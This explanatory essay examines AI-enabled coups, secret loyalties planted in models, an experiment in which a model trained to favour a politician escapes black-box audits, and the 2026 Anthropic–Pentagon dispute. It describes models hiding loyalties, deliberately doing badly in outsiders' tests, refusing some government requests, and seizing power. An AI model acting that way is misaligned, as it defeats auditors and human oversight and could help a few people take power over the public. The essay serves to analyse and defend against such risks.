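Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader, which could come about without any plot. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. In another, a company's managers reject ethical limits on its AI engineers because the limits would slow down work, so the AI engineers will carry out any legal order.

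An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to work for the institution that uses it while serving somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also plant such a loyalty. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to plant one in a prominent model unnoticed, because the training took so much technical work. It would be much easier for an executive whose AI systems did that work.

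The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everybody else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress speeds up, a few months could be a huge advantage. Rising costs or a government takeover could leave only one or two leading developers. Within a company, an executive might demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, supposedly to get more work done. The executive might also be able to hide how capable that version was, because a model secretly loyal to the executive could deliberately do badly in outsiders' tests.

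These developments reinforce each other. For example, openly loyal AI engineers could build secret loyalties into the next model, and an executive with exclusive access could make those loyalties too sophisticated for anyone else to detect.

### One route from a company to a coup

The table follows one of Forethought's routes, which begins years before any weapons are involved, and adds the institutions that could interrupt it.

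| Stage | What happens | Who could stop it | Why they might fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation | AI systems that obey management replace most of a company's researchers | The board and employees | Competitors are doing the same, so objecting looks like a way to lose |
| Tampering | The head of the company has the AI workforce make the next model secretly loyal | Staff who review code and training | Few people still see this work |
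| Inheritance | Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next and conceals it in tests | Outside auditors | The company's AI is better than theirs, or the company limits their access |
| Purchase | The armed forces buy autonomous systems that the company's AI designs or runs | Procurement officials, legislators and rival suppliers | One supplier is far ahead, or a crisis rushes the decision |
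| Seizure | On the head's order, some of the systems take over the government | Soldiers, courts and the public | The plotters don't need soldiers, and strikes achieve little if AI does most of the work |

The plotter would not need the whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

The plan needs all five stages to succeed, which is a reason for some scepticism. If each had an independent, even chance, the plan would work only about 3% of the time. But the chances aren't independent, because a company with a very large technical lead would find it easier to deceive its auditors, win the military contract and outwit its opponents. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether one developer gets far ahead.

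Inspecting AI systems when the military buys them may be too late. By then, the company's internal systems could already be secretly loyal and could work hard to help the military versions pass inspection. It would be safer to check the models the company uses for its own research, even though they seem unrelated to the military.

A head of state could also seize power without robots. In Forethought's scenario, a leader puts all advanced AI development under a new government agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win elections, watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against his opponents. Eventually so few checks remain that he can dissolve the legislature. Parts of this could be legal. Governments often have powers they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws only against his opponents. This route seems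 more likely than a robot coup in the near future, because it only speeds up what elected leaders already do.

### Why alignment doesn't settle the matter

According to Forethought, AI-enabled coups are a risk whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, developers could align AI with one person's wishes rather than the good of society, which would give that person a reliable tool for a coup. If alignment fails but nobody notices, a plotter might still launch a coup with AI that only appears loyal. The coup could succeed until the AI systems seized power themselves. Only obvious misalignment would be likely to deter a plotter.

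This qualifies the earlier point that large-scale misuse requires aligned AI. To attempt a coup, a plotter only has to believe that the AI is aligned. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that power-seekers who worry about misalignment could be less willing to rely on AI, because it might act against them. Progress on alignment could remove this deterrent.

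Some safety work reduces both dangers, however. A company could inspect its models for hidden goals. It could also log what its AI agents do, which could expose a misaligned agent or a dishonest executive, if the executive doesn't control the logs.

### Why defences against outsiders don't stop insiders

Most defences against misuse assume that the developer is trying to prevent it. But the head of the company can order a version that never refuses harmful requests, and the people who monitor its use work for the company. Companies already make such versions for research, and Forethought notes that staff have had access to them. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse also assumes that the developer opposes it, so it leaves out these cases, which Ngo's term "misaligned coalition" would cover.

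People who plan for insider threats may still overlook the leaders of the company or state. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insiders among those who might tamper with a model, alongside states, terrorists and misaligned AI. It describes insiders as having legitimate access and a good knowledge of the system, but as limited to their own access and expertise, and as facing criminal prosecution if caught. That description fits an engineer with a grievance, but a chief executive can order more access, and a head of state may control the prosecutors.

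Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior people in a company. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would have to review all the code. Access to versions without safeguards might also need several people's permission. The company would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that anyone could tell if the model later changed. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty planted during training, so the reviews matter too.

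Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove all these protections, but thinks they would still help. Many potential plotters are probably opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. Removing a protection would also annoy other powerful people, and would be harder to justify if the protection was only a small burden and everyone knew why it was there. This seems right about company heads, who answer to boards and investors and need their staff, but less convincing about a president with emergency powers.

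### Would existing checks hold?

Hadshar sets out the case against worrying about extreme concentrations of power. AI may be less transformative than people expect, or competitors may keep up with the leader. Voters, judges, journalists and most of today's powerful people would lose out if a tiny group took over, so they have strong reason to resist.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, her main reply is that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds. They may not work against organisations with vast AI workforces. People also might not realise in time what was happening, especially if they relied on the powerful group's AI for information.

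Existing checks are stronger than this reply implies in one respect, because a legislature can attach conditions to a military budget years before the army could depend on machines. The objection therefore holds fairly well for the route through a company, as long as no war or emergency rushes the purchase of these machines. It is weaker for an elected leader who gradually takes over the courts and the electoral commission, because he is attacking the checks themselves.

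Another objection is that coups are the wrong worry, because citizens could lose power gradually. Hadshar takes this seriously, although she co-wrote the work on coups. She described a future United States to Qureshi in which elections still happen, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and voters elect whoever offers the most generous benefits. Most people are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and influence what everyone else believes.

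Citizens in this story have lost their leverage. They can't strike, because nobody needs their labour, and the government has less reason to care about their prosperity because it taxes AI companies instead of wages. There may be no illegal order for an AI system to refuse or secret loyalty for an auditor to find. Much of the harm is structural, but the companies that bias their systems on purpose are misusing them.

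Hadshar agreed with Qureshi that deliberate plots were more worrying than structural forces, but said she was confused about where the distinction lies. The two dangers are connected, since a population without leverage would find it harder to resist a coup. But they need different remedies. Hadshar favours countering gradual erosion with AI tools that help people understand events, and by giving several branches of government access to the best systems.

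### Where other writers put the same danger

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) classifies concentration of power as malicious use, alongside bioterrorism. It calls this "top-down" misuse, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. The paper also warns that trying to prevent bottom-up misuse can enable the top-down kind. A government that fears terrorists may watch everyone closely and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority, which could then make its own rule permanent. AI could also help a regime survive its dictator's death, which has often been a chance for reform.

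Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that society needs a balance, and suggest four measures: better biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, research on detecting unusual behaviour, and legal liability for developers. One reader of an online version objected that none of these limits what governments can do, and that restricting who may publish models would give companies, and indirectly governments, more power. The reader is right about the four measures. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that in an ideal world, strong checks and balances would apply to whoever controls AI, and nobody could use monitoring to suppress dissent, but they describe this outcome without saying how to reach it. Elsewhere in the paper they propose public control of general-purpose AI, which would make limits on governments even more important.

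Other classifications put this danger in a different category from misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power concentration as a systemic risk, one that emerges from collective dynamics and doesn't require any single AI system to behave badly. That description fits Hadshar's story about elections better than a coup, because somebody has to plan a coup.

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats AI-enabled coups as misuse but discusses "misuse for seizing power" separately from misuse for destruction. He worries about destruction mainly because AI could give individuals and small groups abilities that only experts have now. Those he thinks might seize power, including AI companies, already have a lot of it. This seems the best of these classifications because it treats a coup as deliberate and makes clear that keeping AI away from the public won't stop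 one.

*Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive named the concentration of power and a loss of control over alignment as the two main dangers of AI. Later that month, Altman and Dario Amodei warned the UN Security Council that rapid progress could concentrate power, according to *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (Open Magazine, 2026). Both men run companies that could gain this power, so the limits they accept on themselves are better evidence of their concern than their speeches.

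Experts also see the centralisation of power as a serious risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. Their average estimate was 18% for the centralisation of power and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, a difference well within the margin of error. The centralisation category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so 18% isn't an estimate of the chance of a coup.

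Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, at a handful of organisations, and even fewer working on it full time. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants for it, worth $4 million. These numbers cover what 80,000 Hours had heard about and may have grown since. They also leave out the many lawyers, officials and campaigners who work against concentrated power in general, though some of their work would also help against AI-enabled coups.

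### Rules for the model itself

A model that refuses to help with a coup could provide the check that soldiers and officials might have provided by refusing. Forethought recommends that developers write such refusals into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. It says models should obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. The rule against secret loyalties is necessary because inserting one may not be illegal.

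Anthropic adopted a similar idea in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning is close to Forethought's: seizures of power have always needed many people to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of those people and refuse, like a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution absolutely bans Claude from helping with the most extreme attempts to take control of society. OpenAI's Model Spec also includes relevant commitments, such as not allowing people to use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

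Anthropic's rule covers the company's own leaders, which its usage policy does not. But those leaders also control Claude's training and could produce a model without the rule. The constitution doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models either. Under the constitution, Claude should not resist retraining or shutdown, even if it believes that Anthropic is guilty of serious misconduct. It may stop helping, but it may not deceive or sabotage. This is the conflict over corrigibility again, since a model that could resist a plotter could also resist correction. The rule therefore doesn't make a coup by insiders impossible, but they would have to retrain the model first, which takes time and gives colleagues a chance to notice.

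A more basic objection is that an AI system can't judge which uses of power are legitimate. Suppose two candidates both claim to have won a presidential election, two courts disagree, and each candidate orders the army's AI systems to secure the capital. Forethought considers several ways to handle such cases and finds a danger in each:

- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the writers enormous power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
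- It could predict how an official committee would rule, but then the committee could stage a coup. People accept a supreme court's rulings today partly because they could ignore it if it declared itself the government.
- It could interpret the rules for itself, but it might act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Forethought mainly recommends testing models and their rules against a huge number of difficult cases, including absurd ones, and choosing the principles that produce the fewest catastrophic failures.

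Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and the press will still be able to hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These tests don't settle the disputed election, but a company head who secretly makes military systems loyal to himself clearly fails them. Human soldiers have to make such judgements too, and few people conclude that soldiers should obey every order. AI adds a new danger because thousands of copies of one model would all make the same mistake at once. That is a good reason for the armed forces to buy from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends.

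Refusals also depend on the model recognising that it is helping with a coup. Much of the work for a coup would look like ordinary lobbying, legal research or computer security, and the pattern might be visible only across many sessions. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep logs of such work and later check them against each person's official duties.

### Audits for secret loyalties

Forethought also wants independent auditors to look for hidden objectives, since a model with a secret loyalty might follow its published rules perfectly until the right moment. The auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that trained it.

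Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could manage with less. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a model anyone can download, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, at most 2.5% of those where the user's views didn't fit, and at most 1% of those where the politician was someone else.

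The auditors could only talk to the models and read their replies. They tried five techniques, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. None worked unless the auditors knew which politician the model served, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. An automated auditing agent also failed without the name. Once the auditors had the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17% of attempts on the three models.

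The success rate is more useful than it sounds because an auditor can ask many times. The paper suggests that auditors work through a list of likely beneficiaries, such as the company's founders and the head of government. But the success rate fell to 3% or less in versions where the planted conversations made up a smaller share of the training data.

Inspecting the training data worked better. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of the data, it could identify planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though less precisely than when they were more common. This is encouraging for detecting a rogue employee or a foreign agent. But the head of a company could give auditors a clean copy of the data, so auditors need a way to confirm that their copy matches what the company used.

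The experiment used small models and a crude loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range of loyalties. At one end, a model takes a fixed action in response to a fixed trigger. At the other, it judges for itself when and how to help. Loyalties of the second kind might be harder to detect, because no particular phrase or action would reveal them. But auditors who could examine a model's internal activity would have an advantage that Lamerton and Roger's auditors lacked.

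Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) that researchers should prioritize the problem. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model in public use can give one person's views special weight without its users being told. It doesn't prove that anyone planted a loyalty, since a model might develop this behavior by accident.

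### Sharing access without arming terrorists

If several institutions have equally good AI, none of them can easily overpower the others. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their most powerful systems more widely. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access, because wider sharing would also help terrorists, who need only one copy of a dangerous model.

Forethought proposes different access rules for different AI abilities. It would make skill at political strategy and general office work available to the public wherever possible, because many people would benefit and catastrophe seems unlikely. Hacking ability would go first to those who defend critical systems. A company's employees and auditors would share the ability to do AI research, so that no executive could give an AI system a loyalty that nobody else could detect. The ability to develop weapons would stay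 restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

This removes much of the conflict, because preventing a coup only requires that legislators from all the main parties, auditors and other independent bodies can use, or at least monitor, whatever the president and the company's executives can use. Some danger remains, because a dangerous model could leak from each additional institution. A single national AI project would be easier to guard against thieves and might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. But it would also create the central point of control that a plotter needs, so Forethought advises against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

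The leading companies disagree about how open to be. In TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*, Altman criticises people who are so worried about AI's dangers that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". The article contrasts this with Amodei's warnings about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, and notes that OpenAI has released two models for anyone to download while Anthropic has released none. But publishing older or weaker models does little to reduce exclusive access if a company keeps its best systems to itself.

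Some remedies may only move power from one group to another. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but may make one by the government easier. Audits for secret loyalties could have a similar effect, because they would prevent a well-meaning company from secretly adding a way to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power.

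A hidden switch would be a poor safeguard anyway, because a company head who wanted power could use it just as well. Forethought prefers contracts between companies and governments that openly restrict how officials can use AI and give each side a veto over especially dangerous uses. A government can't change such a contract alone, but it may be able to punish a company that insists on keeping to it.

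## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides whether a government's use is misuse

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US Department of Defense could use Claude, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. A federal judge in California ruled that the declaration illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. A month later, two of three appeals judges in Washington upheld a parallel order against the company. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether elected officials or the supplier should set the limits on a government's use of AI, and each thought the other might misuse it.

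### How the dispute developed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

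In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department.

On 24 February 2026 the head of the department, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products might be used for spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential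 to national security, not a danger to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "we are very close here".

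Anthropic sued in two courts because one of the laws requires challenges to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

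Lin gave her final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court agrees to rehear the case, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin ruled against the wider measures, including the government-wide ban.

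### Why the courts disagreed

The table compares Lin's ruling with the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined.

| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the law covers | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
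| Was Anthropic a risk? | No, because nothing suggested that it would secretly sabotage Claude | Yes, because it builds restrictions into Claude that had already blocked government tasks |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand | The department gave prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

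Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse some requests is hardly an adversary, but one could say it manipulates the product's design. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own statements show that it had different threats in mind. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

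The judges also drew different conclusions from similar events. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Lin saw nothing in this that resembled sabotage. The majority thought a dispute over a current operation had left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". These conclusions are compatible, because the events are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its product but reasonable evidence that Claude might sometimes refuse an order.

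The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. It also cannot see what the military asks Claude, and the department tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

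That danger is harder to dismiss. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the department's tests would miss such tampering. But those tests mostly consist of giving the model realistic prompts and studying its answers, and auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment could not find a secret loyalty that way unless they knew whom the model served. The tests have the same weakness with every supplier's models, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The danger is therefore a good reason to inspect the training of all the models the military buys rather than to exclude only Anthropic.

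At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao seemed worried that Claude might behave unpredictably, rather than that Anthropic might sabotage it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Unpredictable behavior is misalignment or error in the model, whereas sabotage would be misuse by its supplier. Anthropic itself gave unpredictability as one reason for not wanting Claude to choose targets.

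### What each side feared

Anthropic justified its two limits on partly different grounds. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. This is a concern about accidents and misalignment, and it would apply even if every order were lawful and wise. Anthropic had a similar concern about surveillance, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also objected to surveillance in which Claude did exactly what its user intended. Amodei wrote to the department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and said publicly that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values.

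To understand the objection, suppose a government agency buys the location records of everyone in a city from a data broker, as it already can. Twenty years ago it would have needed thousands of analysts to work out where each resident worships, which political meetings they attend and whom they meet. The cost of hiring them protected most people even where the law did not. An AI system could do the analysts' work, which would remove that protection without a new law.

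The government replies that voters choose the officials who command the military and did not elect Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief, not a technology company. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and the department has no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

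The department also worried that a commander under attack could not wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief for the government.

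These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The department was right to settle the terms in advance, because a supplier's limits become more like a veto when the military depends on its product and needs months to replace it. It is harder to see why the department also needed to declare Anthropic a security risk. News reports suggest that the National Security Agency began using the company's Mythos model in April, and that White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model.

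The label could deter other companies from setting limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar objection. Many companies sell the same product to the military and to everyone else, which weakens the government's possible reply that a company can avoid the label by not seeking military work. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

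### Three standards for wrongful surveillance

People could call a government's use of AI "misuse" because it breaks the developer's terms, breaks the law, or is illegitimate under constitutional principles or human rights. These three standards often lead to the same conclusion, but the table includes some cases where they don't.

| Use of an AI model | Does it break the developer's terms? | Does it break the law? | Is it illegitimate? |
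| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An intelligence officer tracks a former partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police with a warrant search a bombing suspect's messages | Possibly, unless the police have a special contract | No | No |
| An agency buys data on everyone in an American city and profiles each resident | Yes under Anthropic's limits; probably not under "all lawful uses" | Unsettled | Probably |
| An authoritarian state lists its critics, as its own law requires | Not if the state controls the developer | Not that state's law | Yes |
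| Campaigners in that state identify secret policemen who torture prisoners | Possibly | Yes | Probably not |

Anthropic and the Pentagon were really arguing about the city case. American law restricts how agencies collect information more tightly than how they analyse it, and the courts have not settled when an agency needs a warrant for data it can buy. The department's lawyers might therefore conclude that profiling a city from purchased data is lawful and does not count as mass surveillance, so Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal does not rule it out.

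If only the developer's terms mattered, whether the agency was misusing AI would depend on whose model it used. The profiles would be misuse if Claude produced them, but not if the agency used a model whose developer had agreed to all lawful uses, even though the residents would be equally exposed. Shah and colleagues' definition has this problem. Developers can also easily change their terms, as Anthropic did when it gave up most of its limits during the negotiations. And terms can be impossible to enforce. Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would have had to trust the department to respect the limits or hope that somebody reported a violation.

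The law has a better claim to authority, since elected legislators write it and independent courts interpret it. But the agency's own lawyers interpret it first, often in secret, and people who don't know the government is watching them cannot sue. Legislators may also take years to respond to a new technology. In an authoritarian state, the law may require the surveillance, and only the campaigners in the table's last two cases would be breaking it.

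Judging by legitimacy handles those two cases much better, but there is no agreement on who should decide what is legitimate. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy, and a government will say that its surveillance has a purpose and so isn't arbitrary. Even with a written constitution and two centuries of precedent to guide them, Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about whether the government had violated Anthropic's rights. If every supplier enforced its own idea of legitimacy, a company with worse judgment than Anthropic's could obstruct a proper investigation.

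It therefore seems best to treat the law as a minimum and let suppliers negotiate stricter terms openly, as long as the government can buy elsewhere and does not punish them for asking. Arguments about legitimacy are then reasons to change the law. Congress could decide, for example, when an agency needs a warrant to profile people from purchased data. That law would bind every agency and supplier, and would do more for the residents than a clause in one company's contract. It would not help if the legislature had already lost its independence, which is when a supplier's refusal would matter most. But a government that its legislature could no longer check would probably have little trouble replacing the supplier.

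### Could alignment become a tool for censors?

The techniques that let Anthropic train Claude to refuse requests can also be used for censorship. Ball and Hackemann, who described the lists of prompts that Chinese companies must train their models to refuse, propose a definition of misuse based on legitimacy. They count a use of alignment techniques as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see what is happening or do anything about it. They think governments and the companies that train the models are the most likely to misuse these techniques, which would make both the Pentagon and Anthropic potential misusers.

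Anthropic's two limits don't look like misuse under this definition. The company wrote them into a contract, and the Pentagon could read them and choose another supplier. A secretly poisoned model would fit the definition much better, because its users could not see the change.

Ball and Hackemann show that a censor can intervene at three stages:

- **Before training**, it can filter the text from which the model learns. This is expensive, but the model cannot repeat a fact that it has never encountered unless somebody supplies it later.
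- **After the initial training**, it can reward the answers it likes or have the model follow written principles. This costs less, though people with access to the model's weights can often undo it.
- **While people are using the model**, it can add hidden instructions or block answers. This costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately.

Ball and Hackemann give examples from governments and companies. Financial Times journalists saw a Chinese model write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of these changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, so the person who controls a model may not get the result he wants. Censorship can also spread by accident. Western models give censored answers when people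 write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available for training.

The danger grows as more people get their information from chatbots. In a survey of six countries, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. A handful of companies make the leading models, so a decision by one company, or one government's pressure on that company, can affect people around the world.

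A model that quietly leaves things out may be more useful to a censor than a ban, because a ban is obvious and the model may keep its users' trust. The best reply to Ball and Hackemann's warning is that the same techniques can train a model to refuse to help a censor. A model trained without them would sort through millions of messages for the secret police and help terrorists. The danger depends on who chooses the model's values and whether anyone else can check them, and abandoning the techniques would solve neither problem.

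This reply works less well where the state controls the developer, since that developer won't train its model to refuse the state. Ball and Hackemann therefore want tests for political bias and missing information that outsiders can run without the developer's help. They also want developers to disclose their training methods to independent auditors, and enough competition that people can choose between models with different values.

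Competition would help a citizen who suspects that one chatbot is hiding something, because they can ask another. It does much less to restrain a government buying AI for surveillance, because the government can find a supplier that doesn't object. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.
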